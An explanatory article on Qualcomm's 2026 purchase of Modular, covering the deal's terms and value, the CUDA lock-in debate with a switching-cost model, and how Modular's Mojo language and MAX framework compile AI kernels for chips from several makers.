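# Qualcomm's purchase of Modular and the future of cross-vendor alternatives to CUDA

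## What Qualcomm bought

Modular is a software company in Los Altos, California. Its products let developers write an AI program once and run it on chips from several makers. Qualcomm, an American company best known for smartphone processors and modems, agreed in June 2026 to buy Modular for shares then worth nearly $4 billion. It completed the purchase at the end of July.

Modular sold software and no chips, so the description of it as a chip startup in some press reports is misleading. It owned a programming language and a set of tools built around that language, and it had a reputation for not favouring any company's hardware. That reputation had value because so much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's language, compiler, libraries and tools for programming its own chips. A customer who wants to buy chips from a company other than Nvidia has to replace a good part of CUDA.

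### The chips and the programs that run on them

An AI model is mostly a large collection of numbers, and running one mostly means multiplying grids of those numbers (matrices) together. An ordinary processor, or CPU, does this slowly because much of the chip is devoted to handling varied instructions one after another. An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, with many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time and fast memory close by to supply them with data. The most familiar accelerators are GPUs, which Nvidia and AMD first developed for computer graphics. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has one called Trainium. Many phones and laptops also contain a small accelerator, usually called an NPU.

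A kernel is a small program that runs on an accelerator and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most developers never write one. They write a line of Python to multiply the matrices, and the software underneath picks a kernel that somebody else wrote. Whoever wrote it had to decide how to cut the matrices into blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory, in what order to load the blocks, and how to share the work among the arithmetic units. The best choices depend on the chip, so a kernel tuned for one GPU may run poorly on the same maker's next model and often will not run at all on another maker's chip.

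A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a particular chip and reorganises the program so that it runs faster. Different families of chips have different instructions, so each family needs its own compiler support. Modular's business depends on a single compiler being able to produce good instructions for several families, so that programmers can keep one version of their source code.

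Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A developer pays for training up front, whereas inference costs money every time a user asks a question. *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push* (Rooprai and Varghese, Reuters, 2026) notes that Modular's software is mainly for inference, which is probably an easier place than training to challenge Nvidia. NAND Research, an analyst firm that also advises technology companies, judges CUDA to be strongest in training and thinks a portable software layer has the most leverage in inference (*Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer*).

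### Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud

Modular's main products sit one on top of another, and different people use each.

Mojo is a programming language with syntax similar to Python's, which most AI developers already know, but it compiles to code that NAND Research describes as comparable in speed to C or CUDA. It is best suited to specialists who write kernels. They write the source once, and the compiler generates a separate version for each type of chip.

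MAX is the framework for building, compiling and serving models, with kernels written in Mojo. It turns a team's model into an optimised package and starts a server that applications can query. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a program written for that format should need few changes. Teams without their own model can choose from several hundred ready-made ones, according to *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (Deutscher, 2026). Another component, Mammoth, spreads the work over many machines.

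Modular Cloud is the paid service, for customers who don't want to run the servers themselves. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026) lists it as one of several ways to deploy the software. Cloud customers run MAX, which in turn runs kernels written in Mojo, but they don't need to know either.

By the time of the deal, Modular had open-sourced a large collection of its kernels, but not the whole stack. It opened more of the code in August 2026.

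### The founders and their money

Chris Lattner and Tim Davis, who had both worked on Google's TPU chips, founded Modular in 2022. The company continues Lattner's earlier work on compilers. He was already one of the best-known compiler engineers, mainly for LLVM, an open-source toolkit for building compilers. A compiler built with LLVM translates a program into a common intermediate form, then translates that into instructions for a particular chip, so someone adding a new chip does not have to start again for every programming language. Lattner later created Swift, Apple's language for writing apps, and briefly ran the Autopilot software team at Tesla. At Google he helped start MLIR, which extends the idea behind LLVM by representing a program at several levels of detail. This suits AI accelerators, whose designs are unusual and varied.

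Investors had put $380 million into Modular by the time of the sale. The largest part was a $250 million round in September 2025 that valued the company at $1.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Qualcomm nearing deal for AI chip startup Modular, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The backers included Greylock and GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company Alphabet. Alphabet, which designs accelerators, therefore already had a minority stake in Modular before Qualcomm bought the whole company.

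### The terms, and what Qualcomm finally paid

The first public sign of the deal was Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026), published early on 23 June UTC. Unnamed people familiar with the talks put the value at about $4 billion and thought an announcement might come within weeks. Qualcomm announced the deal the next day. The companies may already have signed when the article appeared. Equibles, a site that indexes company filings, lists a Qualcomm notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with a filing date of 24 June and an event date of 21 June.

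Qualcomm (2026) gave no price in its announcement. Quartz (2026) reported that Qualcomm would pay entirely in stock, issuing up to 19.2 million new shares to Modular's owners through a private placement. The $3.92 billion figure comes from multiplying those shares by Qualcomm's previous closing price. Because the companies had agreed on a number of shares and not a sum of money, the deal's value could and did change before it closed.

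Qualcomm had expected to close the purchase in the second half of 2026, subject to regulatory approval, and did so in less than five weeks. In its quarterly report to the SEC, Qualcomm said the deal closed on 28 July and valued Modular at about $3.1 billion, based on that day's share price. Most accounts give the completion date as 29 July, the day of the press release.

| | Announcement, 24 June | Completion, 28 July |
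|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm shares | up to 19.2 million | 18 million |
| Value | $3.92 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Implied price per share | about $204 | about $172 |
| Multiple of the September 2025 valuation | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The lower rows are calculated by dividing the published figures. The share price at completion is approximate because the payment was "primarily" in shares and may have included a small amount of something else. Most of the $0.8 billion difference comes from the fall in Qualcomm's stock, and the rest from the smaller number of shares. The "nearly $4 billion" still quoted is therefore the deal's value on the day it was announced. Modular's owners received about a fifth less, though still almost twice what investors had valued the company at ten months earlier.

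The amount that went to Modular's employees is less clear. WIRED reported in *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* that $300 million of the deal was for the roughly 150 employees. Qualcomm stated in its quarterly report that 4 million of the 18 million shares, worth about $700 million, went to certain executives on condition that they stay four more years. Qualcomm will book part of that amount as pay and part as purchase price. Neither source explains whether the two figures overlap. Even on Qualcomm's figure alone, more than a fifth of the shares depend on a few people staying, which suggests that Qualcomm was buying Lattner's and Davis's team at least as much as the code. Qualcomm had attached a similar four-year condition to some of the executives' shares when it bought Alphawave, a maker of high-speed data connections, for $2.3 billion in December 2025.

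The other holders seem freer to sell. Newsquawk's *Qualcomm (QCOM) selling stockholders may resell up to 17.8mln shares* summarises a later filing that registers nearly all of the new shares for resale. Such filings are routine after a purchase in stock and do not mean that anyone has sold.

### Who runs Modular now

Lattner became Qualcomm's Executive Vice President of Advanced AI Software and Platforms. Davis, formerly Modular's president, became a Senior Vice President and General Manager of Modular, according to Modular's forum post. Going by the titles, Davis now runs Modular day to day, and Lattner has a wider job that includes Qualcomm's own AI software. That job will very likely draw some of Lattner's attention towards Qualcomm's chips.

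When the purchase closed, Qualcomm (2026) said that Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud would continue as products and brands, with more investment than before. WIRED had reported in June that the whole team would move to Qualcomm and that Modular would remain a standalone entity "for the foreseeable future", a phrase that commits Qualcomm to little.

### The share price, and the chips behind it

The timing makes it doubtful that the deal caused the 14% jump in Qualcomm's shares that headlines credited to it on the day of the announcement. The news was out before the market opened, when the shares were up about 1%. By late morning they were down about 4%, Rooprai and Varghese reported, and *Qualcomm Stock Surges 13% After Chipmaker Issues Massive $40 Billion Revenue Forecast* (Raghunath, 2026) gives a price of $197 for the day, about 3% or 4% below the level used to value the deal. The jump came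 in after-hours trading, after Qualcomm had also held an investor day in New York and raised its financial targets.

In its investor-day statement, Qualcomm (2026) forecast $40 billion of revenue from outside the handset business in fiscal 2029, which it called nearly double the target it had set in November 2024. It also forecast adjusted earnings of more than $18 a share for that year. These higher targets seem a much more likely cause of the rise than the purchase of a company with 150 employees. It is hard to tell what investors thought of the Modular deal itself, because Bloomberg had reported it a day or so earlier.

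Qualcomm still gets little of its revenue from data centres. In the quarter that ended on 28 June 2026, its revenue was $9.9 billion. Handset chips brought in $5.1 billion of that, a fifth less than they had a year before. The data-centre business, which Qualcomm reports together with a government unit, brought in at most $165 million, and Qualcomm attributed most of that business's growth to Alphawave.

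Qualcomm has sold accelerators for servers before. It announced the first, an inference chip called the Cloud AI 100, in 2019. At the investor day, it presented two chips from its newer Dragonfly line, the C1000 and the AI300. The C1000 is a CPU with more than 250 cores for servers that run AI work. The AI300 is an accelerator, and Deutscher observed that Qualcomm gave few details about it beyond a promise of much better performance per watt. A new accelerator needs kernels and a compiler before anyone can use it, and Qualcomm now owns a team that produces both.

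### Questions the purchase raises

Qualcomm's June announcement praised Modular's "vendor-neutral developer community" and also said that the purchase would give Qualcomm's new AI hardware the best possible performance from "day-zero". These goals are compatible, but compiler engineers are scarce, and those preparing a Dragonfly chip for launch can't work on AMD's next GPU at the same time. According to NAND Research, the stack supported chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Arm and Qualcomm at the time of the deal. The most practical question is whether it will support the next generation of chips from Qualcomm's rivals, and how soon after launch. On the day the deal's completion became public, Modular wrote that the ecosystem would be "open to all hardware makers". Neither that post nor Qualcomm's two press releases on the deal names a rival's chip or gives a date until which support will continue.

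As Modular's owner, Qualcomm can also decide which licence future versions of the code carry and whose changes go in. An outside developer who dislikes a decision has only the recourse the present licence allows.

The trust of other chipmakers is harder to secure with a document. Modular had always worked with the large chipmakers while competing with their in-house software, but it did not compete with their chips. A chipmaker that wants Modular's software ready on launch day may now have to share details of an unreleased design with a Qualcomm subsidiary. According to WIRED, Lattner used to argue that someone outside Big Tech had to solve the software problem because its causes were "structural". Qualcomm is smaller than Nvidia or Google, but it sells accelerators, so rival chipmakers and developers have to decide whether his argument now applies to Modular.

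## What ties AI software to CUDA

A company is locked in to Nvidia when a rival's chips would do the same work for less money, but it stays because the savings would take too long to cover the cost of switching. A company that buys Nvidia's GPUs because they do the most work for the money is not locked in, since it would buy them even if it had no software yet.

People often confuse lock-in to CUDA with the quality of Nvidia's products. In 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that rivals' chips would cost customers more than they saved even if the chips were free. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites this argument as evidence of deep lock-in, but it is mostly about product quality, because a new company with no CUDA code would lose just as much by filling its data centre with slow chips.

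Nvidia's software makes its product better and also makes it harder to leave, so quality and lock-in are difficult to separate. A new customer who picks Nvidia for its libraries is choosing the better product. A few years later, the same customer has code and staff skills that only fit those libraries, and stays partly because of lock-in. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) describes similar causes of lock-in in business software from companies such as SAP and Oracle: proprietary frameworks, money sunk in installation and training, and routines built around one vendor. The money already spent matters only because a customer who switched would have to spend much of it again.

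### CUDA's layers

A customer who leaves CUDA has to replace only the parts it uses, and customers differ a lot in how many that is.

The lowest layer is the language and its compiler. Programmers write kernels in CUDA C++ or Python. The compiler, which uses LLVM according to Nvidia's *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026), turns them into PTX, an instruction set for an idealised Nvidia GPU. Nvidia's driver then translates PTX for the actual chip, which is why old CUDA programs usually run on new Nvidia GPUs. Other makers' chips don't run PTX, so a customer leaving Nvidia must rewrite or convert any kernels of its own and tune them again for the new chip. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write kernels for GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads, calls the manual effort this takes a major challenge.

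Most of the kernels customers run come from Nvidia's libraries. cuBLAS multiplies matrices, and cuDNN supplies other standard neural network operations. CUTLASS offers building blocks to people who write their own matrix kernels, and NCCL moves data between GPUs. Nvidia keeps tuning these libraries for popular models. *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support*, from September 2026, describes a change to cuBLAS that improves load balancing in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each piece of input. Few customers could write such libraries themselves. If they switch to a rival's chips, they depend on that chipmaker to supply equivalents, and any operation it has neglected will run slowly or not at all.

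Peddie (2026), in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA*, sees Nvidia's advantage here and in developers' habits, and thinks the compiler was never the main obstacle. If so, Modular's most relevant asset may be its kernels and the people who write them. Peddie notes that Mostafa Hagog, one of Modular's engineering leaders, used to run the teams behind cuDNN and CUTLASS at Nvidia.

Nvidia's profilers and debuggers also tie customers to CUDA. Nsight Compute examines a single kernel. Nsight Systems records what a whole program does over time, including its network and storage traffic, and since September it can also identify GPUs that repeatedly slow down the others in a cluster. Compute Sanitizer catches errors such as a kernel accessing memory outside its allocation. A customer who switches to a rival needs equivalent tools, and the customer's engineers will probably take longer to find faults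 until they know the new tools well.

The frameworks sit above these, mainly PyTorch, the open-source Python framework in which most AI developers build models. To run PyTorch on another chip, someone has to write a backend, the code that carries out PyTorch's operations on that chip. Even Google has found this hard. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), Google's first PyTorch backend for its TPU chips, from 2020, required developers to change their source code, took very long to compile, and could not run operations one at a time as PyTorch normally does. Google started again with Meta in mid-2025. The new backend, TorchTPU, covers about 450 basic operations, and Google published its code in October 2026.

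Some rivals save effort by imitating CUDA. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) studied llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers, and found that AMD and Moore Threads mostly contributed thin layers that replace calls to CUDA with calls to their own software. These layers let their GPUs use the code already written for Nvidia's, but Nvidia still controls the interface that its rivals follow.

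Finally, a company that leaves CUDA has to replace its engineers' knowledge. Engineers who have spent years on CUDA know which tricks work on Nvidia's GPUs and where to look when something fails. The company can retrain them or hire others, but fewer people know the alternatives, and there are fewer public answers to copy.

### What leaving costs

A hypothetical company spends $20 million a year on Nvidia GPUs for inference. A rival's chip costs 40% less per hour, but the company's software runs only 80% as fast on it, so the company needs 1.25 times as many hours. The new bill is $20 million × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = $15 million a year. The move takes 20 engineers one year, which costs $6 million at $300,000 each, and keeping the software working on the new chip costs another $1 million a year. The company saves $4 million a year after that upkeep, so it recovers the cost of the move in a year and a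 half.

More generally, let B be the yearly bill, d the discount per hour, s the speed relative to Nvidia's chip, M the yearly upkeep and E the one-off engineering cost. Then:

break-even time in years = E ÷ (B × (1 − (1 − d) ÷ s) − M)

If the part in the outer brackets is zero or negative, the company never breaks even. Now suppose portable software cuts the one-off cost to $1 million and the upkeep to $200,000 a year.

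| Yearly bill now | Method | Speed on rival chip | New chip bill | Yearly saving after upkeep | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | Port by hand | 80% | $15.0m | $4.0m | 18 months |
| $20m | Portable software | 80% | $15.0m | $4.8m | 2.5 months |
| $20m | Portable software | 65% | $18.5m | $1.3m | 9 months |
| $20m | Portable software | 60% | $20.0m | −$0.2m | never |
| $2m | Port by hand | 80% | $1.5m | −$0.5m | never |
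| $2m | Portable software | 80% | $1.5m | $0.3m | 40 months |

At equal speed, the portable software shortens the wait from 18 months to less than three. During the wait, Nvidia may release a better chip and eliminate the expected saving.

But as the portable version gets slower, speed soon matters more than engineering cost. At 65% speed, the portable version still breaks even sooner than the port by hand, but over five years it would earn the company less than $6 million, compared with $14 million for the port. At 60%, the lost speed cancels out the discount, and no reduction in engineering cost would help. A portable stack therefore has to run on many chips nearly as fast as software written for each.

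The size of the bill also matters a lot, because porting costs roughly the same however many chips the customer rents. With a $2 million bill, porting by hand never pays for itself, and even the portable version takes more than three years to do so.

### The case that lock-in is strong

The argument has four steps:

1. Most AI software depends, directly or through a framework, on parts of CUDA that have no equally good replacement on other chips.
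2. Building or adopting replacements is expensive, and some of the expense comes back with every update.
3. For most customers, the saving from cheaper chips is too small or too uncertain to repay this.
4. Because most customers stay, developers write and tune new software for Nvidia's GPUs first, so the replacements never catch up.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies software as the largest practical barrier to adopting hardware other than GPUs. It finds that immature compilers and kernels hold back every alternative it examined more than the chips' raw capability does. AMD also makes GPUs, so its software gap is probably smaller than the survey suggests for more exotic designs.

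The best evidence of recurring engineering work comes from *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving large models on Huawei's Ascend chips. A working deployment needed a specific version of the serving engine, a specific set of patches and many Huawei-only settings. Changing any one of these could silently make the results wrong or the system unstable. Huawei's branch of the software trails the main one, so each new version requires more patching, tuning and checking, which the study calls a "tax". Huawei is one vendor with a small community, so a TPU or an AMD GPU may well require less of this work, though it is unlikely to require none.

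There is also good evidence that new work starts on Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in AI papers and projects that Nvidia's will make up about 91% of the 2026 total. According to *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), scientists who use AI to simulate atoms and molecules run most of their training and inference on Nvidia's GPUs. The roadmap attributes this to CUDA's maturity and the open-source code around it, and adds that these scientists have little leverage to make large vendors support the unusual operations they need.

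The step about savings is the weakest because it depends heavily on the customer's size. It also assumes that each customer pays for its own move.

### Most developers never touch CUDA

Many developers write only PyTorch code, or send requests to a serving engine such as vLLM, which loads a model and answers queries. If a chipmaker and the maintainers of PyTorch and vLLM make that software run well on another chip, these developers have almost nothing to rewrite.

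TorchTPU is the strongest evidence for this view so far. Simpson reports that a developer can move a model by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code, and that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, run without further work. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers use TorchTPU in production, for training as well as inference. Amazon opened a public beta of TorchNeuron, a similar backend for Trainium, at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

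Simpson also concedes that the one-word change will not give a TPU's best speed. The sizes of a model's matrices, the way it divides work between chips and its choice of operations may all suit a GPU better. In the formula above, E falls to almost nothing but s remains uncertain, and restoring it may require redesigning parts of the model or writing kernels for the TPU. The Ascend deployment is also a warning, because its operators used vLLM and still needed the patches.

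The objection refutes the strongest version of the argument, that every customer must rebuild CUDA for itself. But customers may still lose speed if they leave CUDA, and most rows in the table depend mainly on speed.

### Who already uses other chips

By the end of 2025, some of the largest AI developers relied on chips that don't use CUDA. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and its related datasets suggest that Google held more AI computing power than any other company, and Epoch AI attributes the lead to Google's own TPUs. Anthropic used a mixture of Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, equivalent in total to more than a million of Nvidia's H100s. Amazon's Trainium2 plausibly made up over half of that fleet. This estimate is rough because it rests on the size of a data-centre campus that Amazon built for Anthropic and on a memo that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI wrote for its investors.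 Of the figures in its *AI Chip Sales* dataset, Epoch AI has the least confidence in those for Trainium. Still, the estimate would have to be very far off for Anthropic's use of Trainium to be only a trial.

OpenAI's fleet was still mostly Nvidia hardware, but most of its contracted capacity is not. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts of agreed capacity: 10 of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD GPUs and 10 of custom Broadcom chips. Most of the non-Nvidia capacity does not exist yet, so the contracts are better evidence that OpenAI wants alternatives to Nvidia than that its software can run on them.

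AMD's progress is harder to measure. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) describes a partnership meant to give Anthropic capacity that doesn't depend on CUDA. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported in November 2026 that chips from AMD and other smaller rivals were starting to win customers. Air Street Press projects that AMD will account for only 472 of more than 49,000 mentions in research papers in 2026, nearly double its count the year before.

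These cases show that a company can build and run leading AI models without CUDA. They are weaker evidence that ordinary customers can do the same, because Google has spent years on software for its TPUs, and Anthropic's computing bill is so large that a small percentage saving would pay for many porting teams. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies rent many of their chips to others and have to keep buying Nvidia's GPUs as long as those customers ask for CUDA, which limits how much of the market can switch.

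Cloud customers are getting more choice of accelerators. ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026), a Russian summary of an article from the investment site The Motley Fool, notes that Oracle will offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, and that Google and Amazon now sell their accelerators for use in other companies' data centres. A portable stack would probably most benefit customers whose bills are large enough for a discount to matter but too small to justify a porting team.

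### How Nvidia keeps developers

Nvidia has responded partly by making CUDA easier to use. The largest change is CUDA Tile, which Nvidia released in December 2025 with CUDA 13.1. In the older model, known as SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), a programmer divides the data among thousands of threads and specifies what each thread does. With CUDA Tile, the programmer divides the data into blocks, called tiles, and specifies the operations to perform on them. The compiler then distributes the work among the threads and decides how to use the tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that specialise in multiplying matrices. Without CUDA Tile, programmers have to relearn how to use these cores as the hardware changes.

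Nvidia released CUDA Tile with a Python version, cuTile Python. The system is built on Tile IR, a second virtual instruction set that does for tile programs what PTX does for thread-by-thread ones, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Introduces CUDA 13.1 with CUDA Tile* (2025). Nvidia has extended the system quickly. Its *CUDA Tile* page lists posts on a link to OpenAI's kernel language Triton in January 2026, support for the older Ampere and Ada GPUs in March, C++ in May and Rust in September.

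Nvidia says CUDA Tile "targets portability for NVIDIA Tensor Cores", meaning portability between its own chips. A kernel written this way should need less rewriting for the next Nvidia GPU, which makes it easier to stay with Nvidia but no easier to switch to another vendor. Mojo now has to compete with Nvidia's own simpler way of writing kernels in Python. Tile code might eventually help rivals too, because it contains fewer details of Nvidia's hardware and a compiler for another maker's chips could in principle handle it more easily. But Nvidia has no obvious reason to build such a compiler.

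Nvidia also prepares CUDA for new chips before they are widely available. CUDA 13.4 gave developers preview support for Rubin, Nvidia's next GPU design, in September 2026, and version 13.5 added full support in November. Nvidia also works on software outside CUDA. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* found that the company was contributing code optimised for its own hardware to the part of llama.cpp that uses Vulkan, an open interface meant for every maker's GPUs.

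### What the licence forbids

Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the licence published with CUDA 13.3 in May 2026, contains two clauses that restrict the use of CUDA with other makers' chips. One forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the toolkit's output for the purpose of "translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The other permits them to develop applications with the toolkit "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Nvidia last revised the terms in January 2026, but both clauses were already in its *End User License Agreement* (2025). Tom's Hardware found the translation clause as far back as the files installed with CUDA 11.6, but not in those installed with 11.4 or 11.5. It thought the clause was probably aimed at ZLUDA, a project for running CUDA programs on other GPUs, and at some Chinese chipmakers.

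The translation clause covers the output of Nvidia's tools. A company breaks the licence if it compiles a kernel with Nvidia's compiler and then takes the resulting PTX apart to make it run on an AMD GPU. Compiling the company's own source code with another maker's compiler seems to fall outside the clause, because the clause doesn't mention source code and the licence leaves developers the rights to their own applications. The clause about Nvidia GPUs is vaguer and could still cause trouble for a developer who uses Nvidia's toolkit or libraries while building the version for another chip.

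For Modular the translation clause probably matters little, because its compiler works from Mojo source and there is no CUDA output to translate.

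## How Modular compiles one program for many chips

Modular's engineers write a kernel in Mojo with the chip-dependent details left open, and the compiler fills them in separately for each chip. This works well for the parts of a kernel that are much the same on every chip. Someone still has to write the parts that differ, which make up a good deal of the code in the fastest kernels.

### Why kernels are hard to share

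Suppose a model multiplies two 4096-by-4096 matrices. Neither fits in an accelerator's fastest memory, so the kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles. For each tile, it loads a piece of each input, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total and repeats with the next pair. This method works on almost any accelerator, but the best settings, such as tile size, vary a lot between accelerators.

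GPUs run threads in groups that execute in lockstep. A group has 32 threads on Nvidia's GPUs and 64 on AMD's MI300 series. Kernels often add up one value from each thread in a group by halving: each thread in the lower half adds its partner's value from the upper half, then the kernel repeats this within the lower half. Five steps reduce 32 values to one, but they leave two partial sums on an MI300, so the result is wrong unless the kernel runs a sixth step.

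GPUs also differ in the size of the small, fast memory that the threads on one processing unit share. It holds up to 228 KB on Nvidia's H100 and 64 KB on AMD's MI300X. If the kernel works with pieces of 128 by 64 numbers at 16 bits each, a pair of pieces takes 32 KB. An MI300X has room for two pairs, so it can multiply one while it loads the next. An H100 has room for seven, so a kernel can queue several loads in advance and spend less time waiting for data. A kernel written to hold more than two pairs at once won't fit on the MI300X.

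Both chips also have special instructions for multiplying small matrices, but the instructions handle different matrix shapes and require the numbers to be spread across the threads differently. The H100 and the MI300X both have an 8-bit floating-point format with four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction, but most bit patterns represent a number half as large on the MI300X. A kernel written without accounting for this produces wrong results without any error message.

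### A matrix multiplication in Mojo

Mojo functions take two kinds of input. Values in round brackets are supplied when the program runs, as in Python. Values in square brackets, which Mojo calls parameters, are fixed when the program is compiled and can include the number format, the tile size and the chip. The compiler makes a separate copy of the function for each combination of parameter values the program uses, so the tile size becomes a constant in the machine code, and leaving it open in the source does not slow the program.

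The keyword `comptime` marks other work for the compiler to do in advance. A `comptime if` chooses one branch during compilation and discards the rest, so an AMD instruction in a discarded branch never reaches the code generator for Nvidia's chips. Mojo 1.2 added `comptime match`, which chooses among several cases in the same way, according to Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.2 Programming Language Adds Pattern Matching, Improves GPU Support* (2026).

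The sketch below shows how these features fit together in a matrix multiplication. It is simplified pseudocode in the style of Mojo, with invented function names.

```
def matmul[chip, dtype](A, B, C):                # shared
    comptime t = tile_sizes[chip, dtype]()       # chip-specific numbers
    var row, col = my_tile_position[t]()         # shared
    var total = zeros[t.rows, t.cols]()          # shared

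    for k in range(0, A.columns, t.depth):       # shared
        var a = load_tile[chip](A, row, k)       # shared call, chip-specific body
        var b = load_tile[chip](B, k, col)       # shared call, chip-specific body

        comptime if chip == H100:
            nvidia_matrix_multiply(total, a, b)  # Nvidia only
        elif chip == MI300X:
            amd_matrix_multiply(total, a, b)     # AMD only

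    store_tile(C, row, col, total)               # shared
```

The sketch probably makes the method look better than it is. A really fast H100 kernel has some threads load data and others multiply it, which changes the loop itself. It is then often easier to write a separate function for the H100 and use the `comptime if` to choose between functions.

In real Mojo code, the matrices would usually have a type such as TileTensor, which the example kernel on the front page of Mojo's website uses. The type records the matrix's shape and its layout, the rule that turns a row and column into a position in memory. If a matrix with 4096 columns is stored row by row, the number in row i and column j is at position 4096i + j. The 128-by-64 tile that is p tiles down and q tiles across begins at position 4096 × 128p + 64q. If a chip's matrix unit needs the numbers in a different order, the layout can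 change without changing the code that refers to row i and column j. When the shape is fixed in advance, the compiler can also do much of this arithmetic before the program runs.

### From source to machine code

A Mojo program starts on the CPU and controls the accelerator through a `DeviceContext` object, which reserves memory on the chip, copies data and launches kernels. *Modular and Qualcomm* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026), a post on Modular's blog, shows how this works for Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100. The program names Qualcomm's interface when it creates the `DeviceContext`, passes the kernel to `compile_function`, and launches the result. It uses a description of the target chip where the sketch has `chip`.

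The CPU and accelerator parts of a program must use the same format for the data they exchange. Mojo 1.0 no longer lets programmers pass its ordinary integer type, Int, to a GPU kernel. Int's width depends on the platform, and programs went wrong when the CPU and the accelerator had different widths. Programmers must now use a fixed-width type such as Int32, according to Mojo's release notes.

The compiler first converts the source into MLIR, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Релиз языка программирования Mojo 1.2 и публикация кода движка MAX Framework* (2026). Lattner (2025) explains in *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* that MLIR lets compiler engineers define their own intermediate forms, called dialects, each with its own operations and types, while the older LLVM has a single intermediate form. One program can use several dialects at once.

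This matters for Mojo because LLVM's form is close to machine code and has no good way to represent a kernel whose tile size hasn't been set. In MLIR, the compiler can keep the kernel in a general form, run the `comptime` code, fill in the parameters and discard the unused branches. This produces two separate programs, one for the H100 with Nvidia's tile sizes and matrix instructions and one for the MI300X with AMD's.

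LLVM does the last part. For the H100, its Nvidia backend produces PTX, as Nvidia's own compiler does, and Nvidia's driver does the rest. For the MI300X, LLVM's AMD backend produces the chip's machine code, and AMD's driver loads it. For the Cloud AI 100, Reyes and colleagues used LLVM's existing backend for Hexagon, Qualcomm's family of signal processors. Modular therefore didn't have to write a code generator for any of these chips. *Mojo 1.0* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a 2023 talk in which Dakkak, Lattner and a colleague presented Mojo as a language built on both MLIR and LLVM.

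Making so many specialised copies takes time. Linuxiac reports that Mojo 1.2 cut the time to compile Modular's package of neural network operations from 98 seconds to 61.

MLIR on its own gives Modular no lead over its competitors, since they use it too. Lattner lists OpenXLA (the compiler project behind much of Google's TPU software), the kernel language Triton, and parts of CUDA itself among the projects that use it. He also concedes that MLIR has not ended lock-in to CUDA. In his account, most of its early developers left Google, many for hardware companies, and built competing private systems on the shared dialects. The dialects for AI remained incomplete, and nobody produced a full system that developers could simply use. Lattner was running Modular when he wrote this, and his argument also makes a case for its product. But the history supports his narrower point that a good compiler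 toolkit is not enough without kernels, a modelling framework and a server.

### What MAX adds above the kernels

A language model takes hundreds of kernel launches to produce each token. MAX determines which kernels run, in what order, and where their results go.

Developers describe a model to MAX in Python, through an interface similar to PyTorch's. Modular (2026) took this interface out of its experimental stage in January. In eager mode, MAX runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which makes mistakes easier to find. Calling `model.compile()` instead gives the whole model to MAX's graph compiler. The graph is a map of the model in which the points are operations and the lines are the arrays of numbers that pass between them. Because the compiler has the whole graph, it can make improvements that no single kernel could.

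The most important is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose that after the 4096 by 4096 multiplication, the model adds a constant to each column and then sets every negative number to zero. At 16 bits per number, the result takes up 34 MB. Three separate kernels would together write it once, then read and write it twice more, moving 168 MB. A fused kernel applies the later steps to each tile before storing it, so it writes the result only once, moving 34 MB. An H100 can move at most about 3.35 TB per second to and from its main memory, so fusion saves roughly 40 microseconds if none of the data stays in a cache. That saving is significant next to the multiplication itself, which takes at least 139 microseconds at the chip's peak speed.

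The compiler can also plan memory, because the graph shows when the model last uses each result. In a simple chain of layers, two areas of memory can alternate between holding a layer's input and its output, however many layers there are. This leaves more room for the model's weights and for the key-value cache, where a language model stores its intermediate results for the text so far. Reyes and colleagues roughly halved that cache on the Cloud AI 100 by storing it as 8-bit numbers.

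Some models are too large for one chip. Google's Gemma 4 31B needs about 60 GB for its weights at 16 bits per number, and each of the four chips on a Cloud AI 100 Ultra card has 32 GB. Reyes and colleagues had MAX split the matrices in each layer four ways, so that each chip holds about 15 GB. The chips must add their partial results together in every layer before the model can continue, and the time this takes is one of the main things the team still wants to reduce.

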